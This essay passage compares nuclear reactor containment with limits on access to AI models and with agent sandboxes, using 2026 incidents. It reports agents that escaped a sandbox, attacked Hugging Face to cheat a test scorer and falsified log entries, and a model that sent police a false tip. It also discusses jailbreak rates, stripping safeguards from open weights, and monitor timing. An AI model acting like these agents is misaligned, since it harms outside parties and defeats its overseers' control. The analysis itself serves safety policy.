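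The purpose, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains, is to equip trusted defenders before attackers can use AI on a large scale. Defenders finish in time if

L > a + f

where L is how long the restricted model stays ahead of anything attackers can get, a is the wait before defenders receive it, and f is the time they need to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes. Suppose the best models that anyone can download trail the best restricted ones by four months, and defenders wait two weeks for access. They then have three and a half months to do the work. Theft of the restricted model, or a competitor's careless release, would end the head start sooner. The lag in hacking ability may also differ from the lag in general ability.

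A head start of three and a half months is plenty for some software. An early search of the Firefox browser with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Riley reports that Mozilla has already sent out fixes for many of them. Browsers largely update themselves, but a power station may install updates only when it shuts down for maintenance, perhaps once a year, so the same head start is far too short for its operators.

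From April to July 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software early access to its Claude Mythos models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws in those four months. Anthropic's own scanning added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated critical or high severity. If each of those took one engineer a week to fix, clearing them in four months would take about 1,900 full-time engineers.

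These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company thinks they are a large undercount. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A delay helps only as much as people use the time, as with an outbreak from a remote laboratory.

### Fewer users instead of fewer neighbours

Building a reactor away from a city reduces the number of people an accident can harm, while limiting a model to vetted users reduces the number who can cause harm with it. In the earlier formula for harm from a mistaken safety analysis, *e* × *q* × *N*, vetting lowers *e*, the chance of a release, but not *N*, because everyone with a connected computer is still exposed.

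Restricting access to an AI system can still greatly reduce the number of potential attackers who can use it. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious attack. Among 100 million users there would be about 100 such people, while among 10,000 there would be a 1 percent chance of finding one. Vetting should also lower the rate, although someone who steals an approved user's password can bypass it.

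In October 2026 Anthropic merged its access programmes into one with three tiers. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cyber work because the same skill can fix a flaw or exploit it. To test how much the blocks mattered, the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten complicated hacking challenges, five times each, with the safeguards set as they would be for different users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

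| Access | Who may have it | Work it allows | Challenges completed, out of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code and patching known flaws | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams and some individual researchers | Also investigating attacks and analysing malicious software | 4 |
| Red Team | Approved organisations only | Also authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | 34 |

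A further tier, for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls, is open only to a small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government.

The blocks clearly work on someone who asks openly. The test provides much less evidence about an attacker who disguises the request or splits it into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI tested something closer to this and found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, OpenAI also screens requests with separate programs and watches for suspicious accounts, so the attacker's chance should be lower.

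Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version of Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write working demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw. Yet Irregular, a security firm, found Astra broadly comparable to the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, except on long, multi-step tasks. Most of the skills that OpenAI reserves for approved customers are therefore already in the model it sells to everyone, and only safeguards keep the public from using them. Withholding a whole model, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos, is closer to real distance because the public models lack the withheld model's skills and can't expose them if a refusal fails.

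### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change its mind. It can block a user, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. It loses all these options if it publishes the weights:

1. People download the file to computers the developer doesn't control.
2. They can make perfect copies and pass them on, so deleting the original achieves nothing.
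3. They can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further on examples of what it used to refuse. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe this as easy and inexpensive.
4. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anybody use it.

A model file doesn't decay as fission products do, but the harm it can do may still shrink. A model that is good at exploiting old software flaws is less dangerous once people have fixed them. The largest models also need expensive chips, so some people who download them can't run them. Neither limit offers much protection against a dangerous ability that a software update can't counter, such as helping somebody grow a pathogen.

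Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine it without asking the developer's permission, and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company. But nobody can withdraw the weights after a bad result, so the developer needs evidence of safety before publishing. The AEC could let a company build at Lagoona Beach with the expectation that evidence would come later, because it could still refuse to let the reactor run.

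A developer can limit a model to approved users, but theft, like publication, would let others use it without approval. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Many people who work on AI policy think comparisons with nuclear technology do more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that AI has no equivalent of uranium or plutonium, a scarce material that governments can control. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers already get around the controls on them, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Software is easy to copy, and companies want to sell it as widely as possible. Klyman and Piliero add that private firms, which built 51 notable models in 2023 compared with two built by governments,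 are spreading the technology.

These writers are mostly arguing about nuclear bombs and how to stop countries from getting them. Several of their points don't distinguish AI from power reactors, since private companies also build reactors and sell electricity from them. The ease of copying AI does distinguish it, because nobody can duplicate a utility's reactor overnight and run it without the containment building.

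Distance also affects the benefits of reactors and AI systems differently. A reactor thirty miles away supplies the same electricity as one in Queens, though it needs a longer power line. If a developer limits a useful AI function to approved users, most people get none of its benefit. A small hospital without approval might have used the function to find holes in its own network. Without it, the hospital remains exposed to attackers who have something similar, so the restriction can remove some of the safety it was meant to provide.

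Critics can also say that AI harms are diffuse, consisting of many frauds and break-ins rather than a single disaster. Where that is true, experience with reactors is of little help, because frequent harms show up in police and insurance records and people can learn from them. The comparison is more useful for rare and very large harms, where a good record so far is weak evidence of safety.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and argues that AI and nuclear technology don't have to be alike for the comparison to help. Nuclear history offers concepts for thinking about rival powers, examples of ambitious proposals that governments took seriously, and warnings. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. This argument is fair, but it makes the comparison hard to criticise, because the comparison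 counts as useful whether or not it fits.

Hatz's review is more persuasive on domestic safety regulation. Some of the works it covers propose that AI developers should have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, as nuclear operators do. That idea doesn't depend on uranium or distance. But Hatz also notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips. Those controls limit who can train a powerful model, but they do much less to limit who can run one that already exists.

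### Where laboratories are a better guide

Biology has a closer parallel to published weights. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of how researchers had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and the journals published both papers later that year. Nobody could recall them now. But a reader would still need a laboratory and considerable skill to make the virus, while someone who downloads a model can run it on rented computers.

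Laboratories are also a better guide to the hazard, since a dangerous file, like a dangerous virus, takes up little room and can multiply after it gets out. A laboratory's precautions depend more on what it holds than on who lives nearby. Klyman and Piliero suggest that developers assess dangerous models in secure facilities before release, under standards similar to those for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. A government could go further and forbid some training runs, much as the 2026 American policy stops funding for some experiments.

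The comparison fails when the developer wants to sell the model. A laboratory can give the public a vaccine while keeping the virus locked up, but an AI company earns most of its money by giving people access to the model itself.

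## Whether containment of AI systems can be judged adequate

AI developers depend on containment long before they have a product. During training and testing, they run their models as agents that can use tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what they can affect. Several of these sandboxes failed in 2026, and the failures are AI's closest equivalent to the record of reactor accidents.

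### The breach of July 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it never meant to release. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct access to the internet, and those working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate with each other.

Both boundaries failed. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated from inside OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Many of the agents had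 impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got into four accounts at other services. The breach did not affect OpenAI customers' data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI then locked away the research model, paused one kind of training for two weeks and extended its monitoring.

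OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. The company had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it was relying heavily on the sandbox that failed. It later found that restoring ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make an attack on infrastructure more than a hundred times less likely in the same test.

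### Boundaries set up wrongly

Other failures had simpler causes. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On September 20 a research model at OpenAI got past a misconfigured boundary during training and reached the internet. In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents, described in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. In one, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid filling in forms.

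| Incident | Intended boundary | Outcome and harm | Response | State of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No direct internet access and no contact between separate agents | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and took some private data | Two-week pause in some training, and wider monitoring | Tested, but beaten |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Tests that should not have touched outside organisations | Models breached three organisations, and malicious software ran on 15 systems | Halt to external hacking tests, and a pause of several weeks in riskier training | Misconfigured |
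| OpenAI, September | Training without the live internet | A model reached a public chatbot | Pause of 11 days for the most capable models | Misconfigured |
| Anthropic, disclosed in October | Instructions limiting what agents could do on websites | A false police tip and 20 incomplete visa applications | Tighter limits on internet access during testing | Did not cover the action |

A misconfigured boundary is like the containment door that somebody leaves open. Better checking should make such mistakes rarer, and they are little evidence of how good the design was. The July breach at OpenAI is more worrying, because checking the system against its design would not have caught it. But the September failure came after OpenAI had spent two months hardening its systems, so mistakes in setting up a boundary are evidently hard to eliminate.

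OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of its own models attack the containment. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the models found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity". This does not rule out a difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice. The models did find previously unknown software flaws and break out of some of the isolated machines.

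OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed training on October 1. Its most advanced models now train on a saved copy of the web instead of the live one. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that companies would have to move their research teams into their data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, to cut those centres off entirely, and he doubted that this was worth it for one company acting alone (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026)).

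### Has anyone named the worst case?

Premise 1 is that engineers have identified the worst accident worth planning for. AI developers have mostly named kinds of danger rather than a specific worst accident. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three abilities the company would track: making biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. The framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

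Limiting attention to "measurable" dangers can leave some out, much as the AEC's use of "credible" did. In 2025 OpenAI placed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category because they did not yet meet its criteria. Fifteen months later, its agents spent days getting round its safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already covered some internal use of models that might circumvent oversight, but identifying a danger does not establish how strong the barrier against it must be.

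A design-basis accident for an AI laboratory would have to specify the model, the number of copies running at once, how long they could keep trying and which safeguards were off. The number of copies matters because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. The company came closer to a usable definition in October. It now requires its boundaries to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. This is a good standard, but somebody still has to define how sustained and sophisticated those attempts would be.

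### What would count as a dose limit?

The closest thing in AI to a reactor's 25-rem limit is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs those safeguards during development too.

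Anthropic's AI safety levels work similarly, and the company requires stricter precautions for models with more dangerous abilities. It first applied its level 3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

These thresholds describe how dangerous the contents are, as a reactor's heat output does, but they set no limit on how much may escape. OpenAI uses the words "sufficiently minimize" where a reactor rule would give a numerical dose limit. A developer can therefore judge for itself whether it meets the requirement, and a sceptic has no figure to check that judgment against.

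A threshold also needs a consequence for failing to meet it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic has since weakened its commitment. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reactor operator, by contrast, must meet the dose limit regardless of what other utilities are building.

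On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before building a system beyond each threshold. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower.

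Perplexity, like reactor power, is attractive because it is a single number that leaves less room for argument. But it has serious weaknesses, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. Even a perfect measure of ability would measure only what is being contained, so it could not show whether the containment is adequate.

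Time might be a better basis for a limit. Monitoring prevents harm after an escape if

d + r + s < h

where d is the time until an alarm, r is the time people take to decide, s is the time needed to stop the agents and h is the time the agents need to do serious harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring. The alarm came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A new control can then stop the agents within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The total is about an hour, so the margin is roughly thirtyfold.

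This is encouraging, but h was measured on one model with one aim. Agents that worked thirty times faster, or that could do harm with their first few connections, would leave no margin. The replay also used an accident OpenAI had already studied closely, and the company had used hindsight to make a monitor better at spotting that kind of behaviour. The September escape is better evidence because nobody planned it. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later.

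### A hazard that works on its own barriers

Premise 3 is that whatever causes the accident does not also cause the containment to fail. This can hardly be true of an agent that is trying to get out, because the accident is then an attack on the containment. Unlike a molten reactor core, an agent that is blocked on one route can look for another, and in July agents shared what they had learned with others.

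The agents were also less independent of one another than one might expect from their number. Wijk and colleagues studied 533 agents that were active on the shared message board while the attack was under way, and more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Some refused and called the attack unethical. But copies of a model have the same weights, so a weakness in one is probably present in the rest, just as pumps from the same factory may share a fault. A developer who relies on the model's own restraint as a barrier therefore has only one such barrier, however many copies are running.

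The agents also interfered with monitoring, which is supposed to be separate from the sandbox. At least a fifth of those in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained some falsified entries. These were small, easily noticed tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but people and monitoring programs rely on the same records. The agents did not tamper with their written reasoning, and OpenAI found in retrospect that monitors reading that reasoning were very effective.

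That protection may not last. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so it wants the first shared threshold to depend on how well developers can monitor a model. Growing capability would then be a common cause that weakens every barrier a little, making an escape both more likely and harder to detect.

A judgment about containment can also go out of date while the containment stays the same. A reactor's concrete containment wall faces much the same heat after twenty years, whereas a sandbox may hold a stronger model within months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that recent models are increasingly able to sustain long hacking operations with many steps. Reactor cores also outgrew their containment buildings in the 1960s, but this took years, and a utility could not quickly replace an existing core with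 a bigger one.

### Who is the neighbour?

Premise 4 says that the number of neighbours does not matter once each one's risk is low enough. A reactor's owner can at least count the neighbours, but nobody at OpenAI could have listed those at risk before the July test. Those at risk turned out to include Hugging Face, its users and, at another cloud company called Modal, a customer whose application looked useful to an agent. Anthropic's unintended neighbours included the Philadelphia police and the State Department, whose online form received the visa applications, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports.

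The earlier formula for harm from a mistaken safety analysis was *e* × *q* × *N*. For a networked AI system, both *e* and *N* are unknown. *N* depends on what an agent looks for and could be in the billions, so a limit on individual risk alone would be a poor standard. No AI incident in 2026 caused harm close to that scale.

People who can't know that an AI system might affect them can't prepare for it. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". In October the American government began requiring AI companies to notify people their models had affected. This is useful, but the notice comes after the event, too late for people to prepare.

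### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear industry and other hazardous industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Including development matters because all the containment failures described above happened before release or outside normal use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the debate about AI safety cases is still in its early stages.

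In September 2026 OpenAI set out how it would make a safety case before training a new frontier model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he did not know whether this would be enough, but that carrying it out in full would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was. By November the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the July breach showed why developers should not rely on sandboxes alone. The company now combines them with monitoring, controls on the surrounding system and training the model to behave well.

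The AEC could refuse a licence, whereas OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its board judge its safety cases, and the company has not asked for an outside body that could reject them. Its September proposal for international standards would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. In another proposal, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company wanted a federal testing centre to evaluate the strongest models but "not to approve or block deployments". The policy writer Dean Ball thought this reasonable because he did not want testing to turn into a licensing system. Licensing can be slow and can favour large companies that know how to deal with regulators, so his worry is fair, but the AEC's experience with Con Ed suggests that a company learns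 more about the weaknesses of its case when someone outside might reject it.

Outside evaluators have had limited access so far. The July investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted any important removals. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. The investigation is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but it cannot show that the repaired containment is adequate. For a full inquiry, METR would want to run the models itself, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, but a body controlled by its own members would not be fully independent.

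Good evidence of adequacy would start with a stated worst case, including the number of AI agents and the time they have. Testers would then attack each barrier with the others switched off, to see whether one flaw could defeat several. They would use a model at least as capable as the one the barriers are meant to contain. They would also stage escapes without warning the people who monitor the alarms. Any finding of adequacy would expire when a stronger model was introduced.

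Even many failed attacks provide limited evidence that containment will hold. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of success is below about 1 in 1,000 per attempt. A single evaluation with 20,000 agents could then still produce 20 escapes. To show that such an evaluation had less than a 5 percent chance of any escape, testers would need about 1.2 million failures in a row. AI agents can make that many attempts, whereas testers could not run a million reactor meltdowns. But attempts by copies of one model are not really independent, and they provide little evidence about its successor.

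### The comparison with reactor engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think the nuclear comparison understates how hard AI is to manage. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call nuclear plants and weapons "dramatically simpler to manage". Engineers understand the physics of a chain reaction and can calculate what concentration of material will sustain one, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of their systems. Nuclear material also does not plan, improve itself or become more intelligent than its owners.

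They concede that AI could be easier in one way, because people who really understood it could choose how an AI system thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. They add that nobody is close to that understanding. Their most important claim is that an accident with an AI system far more capable than people would leave nobody to try again, whereas after a reactor explodes, other people can study what went wrong and do better.

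One reply is that nuclear experience offers more lessons about organisations than about physics. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares a reactor meltdown with a misaligned AI system taking control. It cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what this meant. Better reporting could have helped, and it would not have required a new theory of how AI systems think.

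Containment failed several times in 2026, but people survived and developers learned from the failures, which can also be read as evidence against the claim that there will be only one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these systems were not superhuman, so the lessons may not apply to one that is. An investigator of the July breach, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The disagreement is about whether AI systems will become dangerous gradually enough for small failures to give useful warning of large ones.

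Many people in the industry also expect AI to help make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody has a good way to check such help, and that a helper would already have to be both very capable and trustworthy. This objection is weaker for containment than for a model's motives. When OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated machine, engineers could see the escape and repair the flaw. A model's report that it found no more flaws is much harder to check, because the model may have missed some or withheld them.

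### Limited and corrected, or overconfident

Developers can fairly say that the failures of 2026 were limited and that they disclosed and corrected them. Nobody is known to have died, and Anthropic described the incidents it disclosed in October as having "minimal real-world impact". In correcting its failures, OpenAI accepted long delays to its research, and its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authority.

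Critics can point out that OpenAI had called its test environment highly isolated before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs to the contrary. On July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about another model whose failures its existing tests had not captured. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

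Both descriptions are accurate, but the small amount of harm is weak evidence that the containment was adequate. People were barely exposed at Three Mile Island because the containment building held, whereas the sandbox failed in July and the harm stayed small largely because the agents were trying to score well on a test and Hugging Face's defenders stopped them. Agents with a more destructive aim would have started with the same access.

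The quick detection in September is a better argument for the developers, because a second barrier worked when the first failed. But it is one case, and OpenAI expects that stronger models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about. The company plans to keep its frontier training off the live internet until better safeguards justify wider access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it has not said what those safeguards would be.
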